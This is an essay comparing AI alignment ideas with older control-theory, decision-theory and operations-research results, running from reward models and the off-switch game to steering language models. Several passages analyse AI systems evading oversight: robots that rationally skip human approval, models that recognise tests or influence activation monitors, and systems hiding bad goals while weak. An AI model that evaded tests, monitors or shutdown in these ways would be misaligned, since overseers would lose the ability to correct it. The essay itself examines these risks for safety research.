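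Developers usually ask people only which of two answers from a language model is better, because comparisons are easier to give than scores. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had a model for such data in 1927. Each time a person judges an item, they perceive its quality with a random error, and they pick the item that seems better at that moment. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied a version with a simpler formula:

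P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is an item's score. A lead of 1 point means that people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88 per cent. This is the econometricians' choice formula with two options and no future. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this model to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a neural network learned scores that made the people's choices as probable as possible. The researchers cited Bradley and Terry and compared the scores to chess ratings. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent.

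Bradley and Terry gave each item its own score, so they could score only items that someone had compared. The main later addition was a neural network, which can score new behaviour, and an agent can then train on those scores. This makes the method practical for language models, but it also lets the agent over-optimise scores that no one has checked.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score that stays the same whatever it is compared with. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different feature. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair, however much data it is fitted to.

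The model also can't distinguish a weak preference from a divided public. If 60 per cent of people strongly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, the model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The gap would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 60 per cent of the time. Some robust training methods treat a share of the labels as uncertain, which makes the scores less confident but doesn't show who disagrees or why.

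Christiano and colleagues' 10 per cent also stands for careless mistakes. The decision researchers' findings suggest a more systematic error, since people in the road-safety study leaned one way when choosing and the other way when naming a price. If labellers give too much weight to the most prominent feature of an answer when choosing between two, averaging over more labellers will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

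### The off-switch game

A machine that is unsure what people want can also ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would choose to ask. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how valuable a particular action would be to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off.

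Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the value will approve the action only if it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, still the best of the three options.

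Ronald Howard set out this kind of calculation in 1966. His example was a construction company bidding for a contract, and he asked how much it should pay to learn the lowest competing bid. The value of perfect information is

E[max u(a)] − max E[u(a)]

The first term is the average result when the decision-maker learns the facts before choosing an action a, and the second is the result of the best choice without knowing them. For the robot, these are 6 and 0. If asking causes some loss, such as the person's time, the robot should ask the person who errs 10 per cent of the time only if that loss is below 4.6.

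Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good. If the person makes mistakes, whether deferring is better depends on how confident the robot is, as the table shows for the same two payoffs.

| Robot's choice | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure |
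| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |

The more confident robot does slightly better by ignoring the person. Sometimes this is right, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would behave in the same way. If the robot's belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

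Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

π′ is how quickly the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, like a lightning strike. The first is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot with no uncertainty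 never gains by deferring to a person who makes mistakes.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. They cite neither Howard nor the statistician I. J. Good, who published a well-known proof of the theorem in 1967, but they do cite Russell and Norvig's textbook, which covers the subject. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Neth (2025), lists Howard among several people who proved similar results and shows where the analogy fails.

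Howard's construction company still makes its own decision after it learns the competing bid, whereas the robot hands the decision to a person. Suppose the robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good could hear the person's answer and then decide for itself. After a "no", it would still think the action had a 68 per cent chance of being good, because the person might have made a mistake. The action would be worth about 0.36 on average, so the robot would go ahead. It would lose nothing by listening, but obeying would mean giving up that expected value. Howard's theory therefore supports a machine that listens to people, which is a weaker property than letting them switch it off.

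In Neth's example, an assistant thinks the value of booking a hotel for its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. An error rate of just over 1.2 per cent in the user's answers is enough to make it book without asking. The off-switch game was meant to make a machine safe without an exact statement of what people want, but Neth argues that whether the machine defers depends on its prior beliefs about what they want, which may be just as hard to get right.

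Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that plans for the worst case may not want information, as the owner who refused the survey showed. In the example above, a strict maximin robot would switch itself off if the person could make any mistake, since deferring might still end in −20. That choice is safe here only because switching off is harmless.

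The original game also assumes that the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

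| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the person approves. The average payoff is then 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best plan is therefore for the AI to act without asking half the time, even though the person makes no mistakes and wants the same thing as the AI.

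Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. When the person knows only some of it, giving them more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount can make the AI defer less. They cite David Blackwell's work from the early 1950s on when one source of information is better than another, and use later extensions of it in their proofs.

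All these models assume that the person has a fixed preference before the machine asks. If people construct preferences as they answer, the machine influences the answer by choosing the question. It could get approval for the more expensive road-safety programme by asking the person to choose between the two programmes, but would probably not get it by asking what the extra lives are worth. Neth notes that a proposal might change the user's preferences, and that a machine might then have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. An off switch would not prevent this, because the person would not want to press it.

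## Are these rediscoveries, and why did the fields read each other so little?

Several of the AI papers described so far reach an older result without citing it. Sociologists of science have long studied such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls a discovery a *multiple* if two or more scientists make it independently. They may make it at almost the same time, or one may make it years later without knowing of the earlier work. As an example of near-simultaneous discovery, Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cites Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed patent applications for the telephone at nearly the same time.

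Merton regarded multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, as normal. He argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, someone will probably solve it, and often several people will. He added that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half without developing it much.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They treated papers as the same discovery if each independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. Breakthroughs did tend to be discovered more than once. The number of repeats had a long tail, with some discoveries recurring far more often than the Poisson distribution Merton had expected would predict.

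Their measure shows that two papers played the same role in later research, but not that they contain the same result. A newer result counts as a rediscovery only if it is substantially the same mathematics and its authors could have found the older work but did not use it, even indirectly through a textbook or a colleague.

The last condition rules out cases like that of the physicist Henry Cavendish, where wider reading would not have helped later scientists. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

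### Backpropagation and optimal control

*Backpropagation* is the standard way to train a neural network. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. To improve the network, a developer needs to know how much a small change in each weight would change the final error. Testing the weights one at a time would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight with one pass forwards and one pass backwards. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, report that this typically takes two or three times as much computation as calculating the error once, however many weights there are.

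Suppose a network has two layers. The first multiplies its input by a = 2 and the second multiplies the result by b = 3. The input is 1, the correct output is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. Going forwards, the values are 2 and then 6, so the error is 1.
2. Going backwards, the loss changes by 1 for each unit of change in the final value, and therefore by 3 × 1 = 3 for each unit of change in the middle value.
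3. Multiplying each of these by the value that entered the layer gives the effect of each weight, which is 1 × 2 = 2 for b and 3 × 1 = 3 for a.

The arithmetic is the same if the two layers are two moments in a flight, a and b are the control settings at those moments, and 5 is the target position. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published gradient formulas of this kind in the early 1960s for optimal control problems, where an engineer looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

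Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, derives both versions by one method. If a plant follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and the cost at each step is half of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the backward pass is

p(t−1) = Aᵀp(t) + Qx(t)

where p, the *costate*, measures how sensitive the remaining cost is to the state. The term Qx(t) is there because the controller pays for errors at every step. A network usually pays only for its final output, so this term disappears and the backward pass of backpropagation remains. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) accordingly derive backpropagation as a simplified version of the Kelley–Bryson formula.

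The one remaining difference was that a network has to use the same weights for every training example, whereas a control problem normally has a single trajectory. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) joins all the examples into one large network with an output for each, which makes training a standard control problem. Stuart Dreyfus, whose book with Bellman introduced Watkins to Markov decision processes, had derived the formulas from the chain rule in 1962. Neural-network researchers later derived them the same way, and Dreyfus wrote that these researchers had "rediscovered" the formulas.

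The mathematics is therefore the same, and the older work was easy to find. Recht could not find Bryson's 1961 paper in his university's engineering library, but the derivation appears prominently in *Applied Optimal Control*, the 1969 textbook by Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho, the engineer who later proposed ordinal optimisation.

It is much harder to establish who used whose work. Olazaran (1991) interviewed several of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s and saw that it could train networks with several layers. By his account, he took it to Marvin Minsky, whose 1969 book with Seymour Papert had been pessimistic about such networks, but Minsky wasn't interested. Werbos's thesis committee wanted more than a method for training networks, so his 1974 thesis applied the technique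 to forecasting in political science. He knew of related work in control theory, and later wrote that he could have derived his method from it but found a direct proof easier.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Werbos suspected his idea had reached them by word of mouth, partly because an official he had proposed the project to later helped fund their group. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publication. Olazaran leaves the allegation open because scientists pass on so much informally. David Parker and Yann LeCun developed similar techniques at about the same time, apparently independently, which makes it more plausible that Rumelhart's group did too.

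No one in these exchanges denied the link to control theory. LeCun wrote in 1988 that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with backpropagation, and said of the 1986 work, "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." Olazaran objects that similarities to control theory don't explain how backpropagation developed unless someone used that theory to develop it. He is right about the history, but a result can be a rediscovery because people reached it without using the earlier work.

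The two fields came close in 1962. In the year of Dreyfus's derivation, Frank Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" for neural networks but had no theory of how well it would work. The artificial neurons of the time switched abruptly between off and on. Their output had zero slope almost everywhere, so derivatives computed with the chain rule could not guide learning. Rumelhart and colleagues used a smooth curve instead. A neural-network researcher who read Dreyfus in 1962 would have had to realize that his formula needed a different kind of neuron to be useful.

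### Info-gap theory and maximin

The backpropagation dispute was about people and credit. The dispute over *info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty, is about whether two pieces of mathematics are the same. The planner starts with a best estimate and a target, then picks the decision that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still meet the target. For the lamp shop, the robustness of an order d is

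α̂(d) = the largest α such that profit(d, s) ≥ τ for every s within α of ŝ

where s is the true share of busy days, ŝ is the owner's estimate and τ is the target.

Suppose the estimate is 50 per cent and the target is an average of £10 a day. Restocking to six still earns £10 if the share falls to 30 per cent, so its robustness is 20 percentage points. Restocking to four fails below 40 per cent, so its robustness is only 10 points. Info-gap theory therefore picks six. (Long and colleagues' robust satisficing picked four for the same target, because it also counts how badly an order misses.)

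The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich argues in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* that this is an instance of Wald's maximin. His translation treats α as part of the decision. The planner chooses an order and a range, and nature chooses the worst share within that range. The payoff is α if the order meets the target and can be set to zero if it doesn't. The pair with the best worst case is six lamps and a range of 20 points, the same as the info-gap answer.

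In 2008, Ben-Haim and a co-author denied that the theory was a maximin model. Sniedovich argues that they did so only because they assumed α must be a fixed number in any maximin model. With α fixed, the two methods can disagree. If the owner plans for any share within 40 points of the estimate, restocking to six could earn as little as £6, while restocking to two always earns £8, so ordinary maximin picks two.

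In a 2007 working paper for Norway's central bank, Ben-Haim and two colleagues had made a subtler defence. They showed an "observational equivalence" between info-gap and maximin but said that the two still differed in behaviour. In the lamp shop, a maximin owner who plans for errors of up to 20 points also stocks six. But this owner has to start with a range of errors, while an info-gap owner starts with a target. The defenders add that a planner who doesn't know how bad things could get can't use maximin at all. In a second paper for the bank, they found that info-gap generally led to less aggressive interest-rate policies than the usual worst-case method.

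Sniedovich has the stronger argument about the mathematics. His translation of info-gap theory into maximin is short and exact, and it keeps nature in its usual role of choosing the worst case. But translation alone is weak evidence of rediscovery, because maximin is so flexible that any ordinary maximisation problem can be written as one in which nature has only one move. Ben-Haim and colleagues are right that a planner asked for a target may choose differently from one asked for a range. Info-gap theory could fairly be described as a special case of maximin with its own advice about where to start. Its defenders were comparing it with maximin in print by 2007, so ignorance can't have kept the dispute going.

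### Which of the AI ideas qualify?

For the AI cases, the info-gap precedent shows why it matters to check whether two methods recommend the same thing, and the backpropagation precedent shows that a known algorithm can still have a new application. The table applies the definition to some of the pairs from earlier sections.

| AI idea and older counterpart | Same mathematics? | Use of the older work | Judgement |
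| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' formula for regressional effects; shrinkage | Yes | Smith and Winkler not cited | Probable rediscovery of an easy result |
| Quantilizer; conditional value at risk | Same ceiling, different purpose | Not cited in Carey's follow-up | Possible partial rediscovery |
| Shield; supervisory control | Same central calculation | Not cited in 2017, but one author knew it | Unclear |
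| Off-switch game; value of information | Yes, until the robot hands over the decision | Textbook cited, original work not | Indirect borrowing |
| Robust preference training; distributionally robust optimisation | Yes | Cited | Borrowing |
| Asking a mentor; dual control | No | Not cited | Resemblance |

Clear cases of rediscovery are rarer than the missing citations suggest. But these pairs attract attention because they look alike, so they can't show how common rediscovery is in AI safety. To measure that, someone would have to check the results and references of a random sample of alignment papers against the older literature. No one seems to have done this, or even to have counted how often alignment papers cite control theory or operations research.

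The closest evidence is a small study of how alignment researchers check their claims, though it didn't measure which fields they read. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers and has reported a pilot with ten. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. An older proof of a paper's result is also a kind of independent check, but authors can use it only if they know of it.

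### Fifteen communities

Researchers outside AI also overlook work in neighbouring fields. Warren Powell, an operations researcher at Princeton, has spent years trying to unify the study of sequential decisions. In *Clearing the Jungle of Stochastic Optimization* (2014), he complains of "a jungle of competing notational systems", and in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), he counts more than 15 distinct communities studying such decisions.

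Some of the confusion comes from the fields using the same letters and words for different things. Powell (2018), in *A unified framework for stochastic optimization*, points out that x usually means a decision in operations research and the state in optimal control. In the lamp shop, an operations researcher would read x = 6 as an order for six lamps, and a control engineer would read it as six lamps on the shelf. To many operations researchers, "state" means something physical, such as the stock, while in engineering it may mean the controller's estimates of unknown parameters.

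Reinforcement learning inherited the symbols s and a from Bellman. But as Powell explains in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, many of its researchers now also read Dimitri Bertsekas's books, which use the control engineers' notation. Powell wrote the piece after a reader asked whether x was a decision and what W meant in the notation Powell had designed to end the confusion.

The communities also state their problems in different forms. One writes an objective and constraints, another writes an equation that the best solution must satisfy, and a third starts with a procedure for making decisions. Powell thinks this causes the most confusion. A reader who knows a problem in one form may not recognise it in another.

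*The communities of sequential decision problems* lists eight names for variants of one task, choosing an option whose results one can only sample. They include "ranking and selection", "Bayesian optimisation" and "multi-armed bandits". Some of the names mark real differences. In a bandit problem every trial counts towards the total, as when a shop tests prices on paying customers, while in ranking and selection only the final choice counts. Powell argues that the same families of methods can serve both. The page also describes how operations researchers developed a line of work on allocating resources over time without recognising any connection to Bellman's. Both groups belonged to the same profession and could read the same journals.

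### Two temperaments

Recht, who worked on certainty equivalence with Mania and Tu, attributes part of the distance between AI and control theory to culture. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a post for his graduate course on feedback and learning, he describes AI as a field where people "just do stuff", patch bugs as they appear and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. He jokes that control theorists want a student to master an obscure branch of mathematics before building anything. They design aircraft and other systems whose failure can be catastrophic, so they put safety first and try to achieve it with more mathematics.

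Recht is dissatisfied with both. Some AI enthusiasts treat optimal control as a universal recipe for decisions that needs only the right cost function and Bayes' rule. Recht replies that exact solutions are out of reach for any problem of reasonable length. When measurements are uncertain, at best there is no known fast general method for solving the problem, and at worst no program can always solve it. He concludes that a "superintelligent optimiser" would not really optimise, and that what it would do instead is "anyone's guess".

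Control theorists fall back on problems they can solve, chiefly linear systems with quadratic costs. Doyle showed that even in these problems, the apparent safety margins disappear once the controller has to estimate the state. In Recht's view, optimal control gives designers "a false sense of interpretability and rigor", and real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

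The contrast explains the missing citations better for AI in general than for the research in earlier sections. The work on Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and Kosoy's delegating agent includes long proofs, so "just doing stuff" doesn't describe it well. Recht's remark that AI safety researchers expect to reach safety by building a superintelligence describes some companies' strategy, but many researchers oppose that strategy.

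Recht's post mentions in passing that robust control is difficult and that universities seldom teach it. He isn't sure that Berkeley, where he works, ever does. This may better explain why the fields read each other so little, since a computer scientist could take every relevant course there and never hear of robust control.

### Why the connections went unnoticed

AI researchers often didn't know the older work, but that leaves open why they didn't. The shielding paper also shows that a missing citation doesn't prove ignorance.

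Poor access to old papers is the least convincing reason. Recht's failed library search shows that a particular paper can be hard to find, but the important results usually reached textbooks. The standard AI textbook has explained the optimizer's curse since 2009, and the control textbook by Bryson and Ho was 17 years old when Rumelhart's group published. The choice of journal for a correction may matter more. Dreyfus published his 1990 note on backpropagation in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics*, an aerospace journal that few neural-network researchers are likely to have followed.

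Differences in vocabulary are a better-supported explanation for why the fields read each other so little. The papers in earlier sections tended to cite older work when both fields used the same name for the idea. Dima and colleagues, for example, cite Simon on satisficing but not the work on chance constraints, a term they don't use. A literature search can miss work that uses different terms. There are exceptions, such as Armstrong's post on satisficers, and the sample is small.

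Differences in purpose make the vocabulary problem worse. A risk theorist defines conditional value at risk to measure how much a bank might lose. Someone looking for a way to restrain an AI agent would have no reason to read the theorist's paper, and might not recognise the ceiling on probabilities even if they read it. Rosenblatt would have had the same difficulty with a paper on flight paths.

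Isolation can also be partly forced on a field. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a deep-learning textbook's statement that the deep-learning community had been "somewhat isolated from the broader computer science community" and had developed its own ways of computing derivatives. It also quotes Hinton, who recalled that deep learning faced a fairly hostile environment and that funding let its few supporters share unpublished ideas in small meetings. Such meetings help a field survive, but its members then learn mostly from each other. Early alignment researchers, who worked out many ideas on their own forums, may have had a similar experience, though this is a guess based on the parallel.

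Incentives are another plausible explanation. Merton observed that science rewards originality so heavily that few researchers stay calm when they learn that their best result is "only" a rediscovery. Navaie notes that AI research rewards novelty and rapid publication. An author gains little from spending a month looking for a predecessor in a 1970s engineering journal. However, none of the cases here contains direct evidence that someone avoided looking, and Könighofer and colleagues credited supervisory control without any apparent harm to their own work.

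### How much harm does independent invention do?

Merton thought that people worry too much about duplication. His main argument was that an unsolved problem is more likely to be solved if several groups work on it independently. If each group has a 30 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent with three groups and 97 per cent with ten, and an eleventh adds less than one percentage point. A funder who pays only one group to avoid waste may therefore get no solution. Merton allowed that duplication can be wasteful for routine problems, which anyone competent will solve once they try.

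He separately argued that publishing a discovery does not ensure that other scientists notice it. If they miss it, someone has to make it again before it can do any good. Backpropagation fits this well. Werbos had the method by 1974, but it changed the study of neural networks only after 1986, when a better-placed group rediscovered it and showed what it could do.

Earlier reading might not have saved those twelve years. Papert told Olazaran that the basic method had long been known and that nobody was paying attention. He thought the famous demonstrations of 1986 were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. Minsky was less sure that the computers of 1970 could have handled them, and said he had thought the method impractical. Both men had argued against neural networks, so they had reason to play down the discovery. Olazaran also points out that researchers in the 1960s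 had tried hard to train networks with several layers and failed. But if Papert is right, the obstacle was a lack of interest, which a citation to Bryson would not have removed.

Independent discovery also gives some confirmation that a result is correct, though less than it seems to, because two groups can make the same mistake, as Merton acknowledged. For example, if both assume that errors are independent, their agreement is no evidence of what happens when errors aren't.

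The harm from not reading a neighboring field is easier to see when people there used the older work every day. Engineers and computer scientists had developed *automatic differentiation*, a family of techniques that calculates the derivatives of almost any numerical program and includes backpropagation as a special case. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) found that machine-learning researchers made little use of the available tools. According to Baydin and colleagues, researchers in the two fields had been largely unaware of each other's work until very recently and had sometimes independently discovered the same results. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers who introduced a new model often worked out its derivatives by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes.

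## Where does the older work not apply to present AI systems?

AI researchers could adopt automatic differentiation unchanged, but much of control theory is harder to transfer. A control engineer usually knows the general form of the system's equations, can measure the system's state or estimate it from sensors, and has a target that the client has agreed to. People who oversee a large language model may lack all three.

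### What is the state of a language model?

The state of a car approaching a wall is its distance from the wall and its speed. Researchers who treat language models as systems to be controlled disagree about what the state is. Perrier uses the network's weights. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the conversation.

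Weights change during training, activations change from one layer to the next, and the text changes with every message, so each suits different questions. A proof about one doesn't automatically extend to the others. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), calls the overlap between control theory and language model research fragmented, "with no unified framework".

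It isn't even obvious that a language model has a state in the engineer's sense. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, sort AI systems into three classes:

- A *static* system has a fixed relation between input and output.
- A *non-stationary* system adapts that relation to the context, but takes all the context from its current input.
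- A *dynamic* system also carries an internal memory from one use to the next.

Developers can test a transformer, the network behind most language models, one input at a time, whereas they can't analyse a dynamic system apart from its history. But an agent that saves notes and rereads them later behaves like a dynamic system, even if the network inside it is a plain transformer. Testing the network alone would miss whatever builds up in the notes.

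Ullrich and colleagues still want to transfer the engineers' way of working. They propose that researchers define stability, robustness and sensitivity in general terms, then make the definitions precise for each class, an approach they call *data control*. They also warn that the relation an AI system has learned may change. For example, a car close to losing its grip turns differently from one in normal driving. They provide a vocabulary but leave most of the theorems to later work.

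### Sensors and targets

Developers can read every weight and activation in their own models, which is more than an engineer can measure in a chemical plant. But they can't directly measure honesty or good intentions, so they rely on proxies. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system being controlled and the reward model supplies the feedback signal. The reward model therefore acts as a sensor, but Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that it becomes less accurate as training pushes the language model towards high scores.

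The target is also uncertain. A thermostat's owner knows what temperature they want, but people may not know how an AI system should act in a situation no one has faced. If they form their preferences while answering the system's questions, those questions can change the target.

### A plant that can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas an aircraft responds to its controls the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The model may have learned from documents about how developers test models.

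An AI model might be able to change the activations that a monitor measures. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tests this by computing a score from a model's activations, telling the model to raise or lower it, and reporting the score after each sentence. The score could change just because the conversation reveals which sentences score well. In some sessions, a different model therefore writes the sentences, so the tested model can't choose them by sensing its own activations. As its title indicates, the study found limited control.

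Three older branches of theory deal with parts of this problem. In game-theoretic control, the designer replaces random disturbances with an opponent. Perrier gives the standard equation for the value W of such a game:

−∂W/∂t = min_u max_d { L + (∂W/∂x) · f }

Here u is the controller's action, d the opponent's, L the loss per unit of time and f the rate at which the state x changes. The solution covers anything the opponent can do, including deception, and the designer doesn't need to know what the opponent wants. But the designer still has to supply x, f and L, which language models lack.

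*Inspection games*, which game theorists developed in the 1960s for arms-control treaties, deal more directly with testing. Suppose a violator gains 1 point if not inspected and loses 9 points if inspected. Inspecting a random 10 per cent of occasions is then enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If an AI model recognises 90 per cent of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test, tests have to make up 53 per cent of all occasions. If it recognises 99 per cent, they have to make up 92 per cent. The theory can therefore be used to calculate how many fewer tests are needed when they are harder to recognise. But it also assumes that the inspector knows the other side's gains and losses, and no one knows how to measure these for an AI model.

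Partially observed control estimates hidden states from noisy measurements, which helps when a monitor is merely inaccurate. If the model can influence the monitor, the usual description of the noise is wrong and the designer again faces a game-theoretic problem. None of the three branches provides a way to determine what the goal should be.

### Perrier's ten layers

Perrier argues most directly for applying the older work to AI. Much alignment research tests particular models, so its results are hard to generalise, and researchers seldom study how separate precautions affect each other. Perrier therefore divides an AI system into ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls. From the bottom up, they are hardware, system software, the AI framework, the model's architecture, training, behaviour, internal representations, safety and alignment, interaction between AI systems, and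 society. These layers help an engineer trace how a failure in one affects another. For instance, bad training data can make a good filter in the behaviour layer ineffective.

To show how two layers could share one piece of mathematics, Perrier offers a toy model of training:

- w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)
- y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of the network's weights, u is the training algorithm's update, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. The list c gives how strongly each weight affects the score, and ξ and v are normally distributed noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a feedback rule uses the estimates to choose the updates. This is the LQG design that Doyle showed can be fragile.

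The first equation is reasonable, since developers choose the updates and computers carry them out. The second can hold only for small changes, because the sensitivities in c change as training updates the weights.

A single score also gives very little information about the weights. If there are two weights and c is (1, 1), then the weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) both score 3, and no series of scores can distinguish them. With a billion weights, the score measures only one of a billion independent directions. If training noise moves the weights in the other directions, the filter's uncertainty grows without limit, and Perrier's equation for its long-run uncertainty has no solution. Developers wouldn't need the filter anyway, because they have the weights on file.

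The target is a bigger problem. As printed, the feedback rule shrinks all the weights towards zero, which would leave a network that ignores its input. A small correction would make the rule steer towards a set of target weights, but a developer who already knew the weights of an aligned model could load them without using the rule. Perrier also writes a version of the cost function with a target for the score. A developer could choose that target, but the score would then be a proxy objective.

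Perrier argues that even approximate models can give useful bounds, in reply to the objection that AI systems are too complex for such models. Perrier also answers the objection from Goodhart's law by arguing that minimax methods can allow for attempts to game the objective. These methods can do so only if the designer's uncertainty set includes the relevant mistake.

### Correcting course during self-improvement

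Feedback could matter most for AI systems that keep learning after release or help to build their successors. Researchers call a repeated cycle of this kind *recursive self-improvement*. Developers could test each version of a system and correct it before it helps to build the next. Navigators do something similar when they send a rocket to Mars. No one can calculate the launch angle precisely enough, so they measure the rocket's course and correct it along the way. Such correction is missing from some arguments about recursive self-improvement, which are based on the assumption that developers must give the first system exactly the right values because any error will grow from one version to the next.

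Suppose a system's deviation from what its developers want grows by 10 per cent with each version, so that after 50 versions it is about 117 times as large. If the developers measure the deviation each time and remove a fifth of it before the next version, it shrinks by 12 per cent per version. They can do this without a detailed theory of self-improvement, just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without a model of the weather.

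Delay can undo the benefit of correction. If the correction depends on a measurement that is six versions old, the deviation swings back and forth by growing amounts. Developers can avoid this by pausing after each version until the tests are complete, whereas an engineer usually can't pause a moving aircraft.

Errors in the tests are harder to deal with. If the measured deviation is always 1 unit too high, the corrections push the true deviation to about 1.8 units on the other side of the target. Critics of the feedback approach add that control theory exists mainly for systems that engineers can influence only in limited ways. Developers can change any weight in a model, so they could train directly on a reliable measure of alignment if they had one, but control theory does not provide that measure.

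Another objection is that self-improvement may proceed in jumps, whereas the calculation above assumes steady growth. A new ability could change a system's behaviour before anyone has made a correction. A system with bad goals might also behave well while it is weak, so tests would show nothing to correct. These objections weaken the case for feedback, but a plan that allows corrections still needs less initial precision than one that doesn't, provided that tests detect deviations in time.

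### Experiments on language models

Toxicity is easier to measure than alignment, and several groups have applied control methods to it. Many of these methods build on *activation steering*, in which researchers record a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and toxic ones, and then shift the activations in the direction of the difference while the model writes.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the network's layers as steps in time. They show that common steering methods correspond to *proportional control*, in which the correction is a multiple of the current error. Such a controller can leave a permanent error, so they use the standard industrial remedy, a PID controller:

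u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

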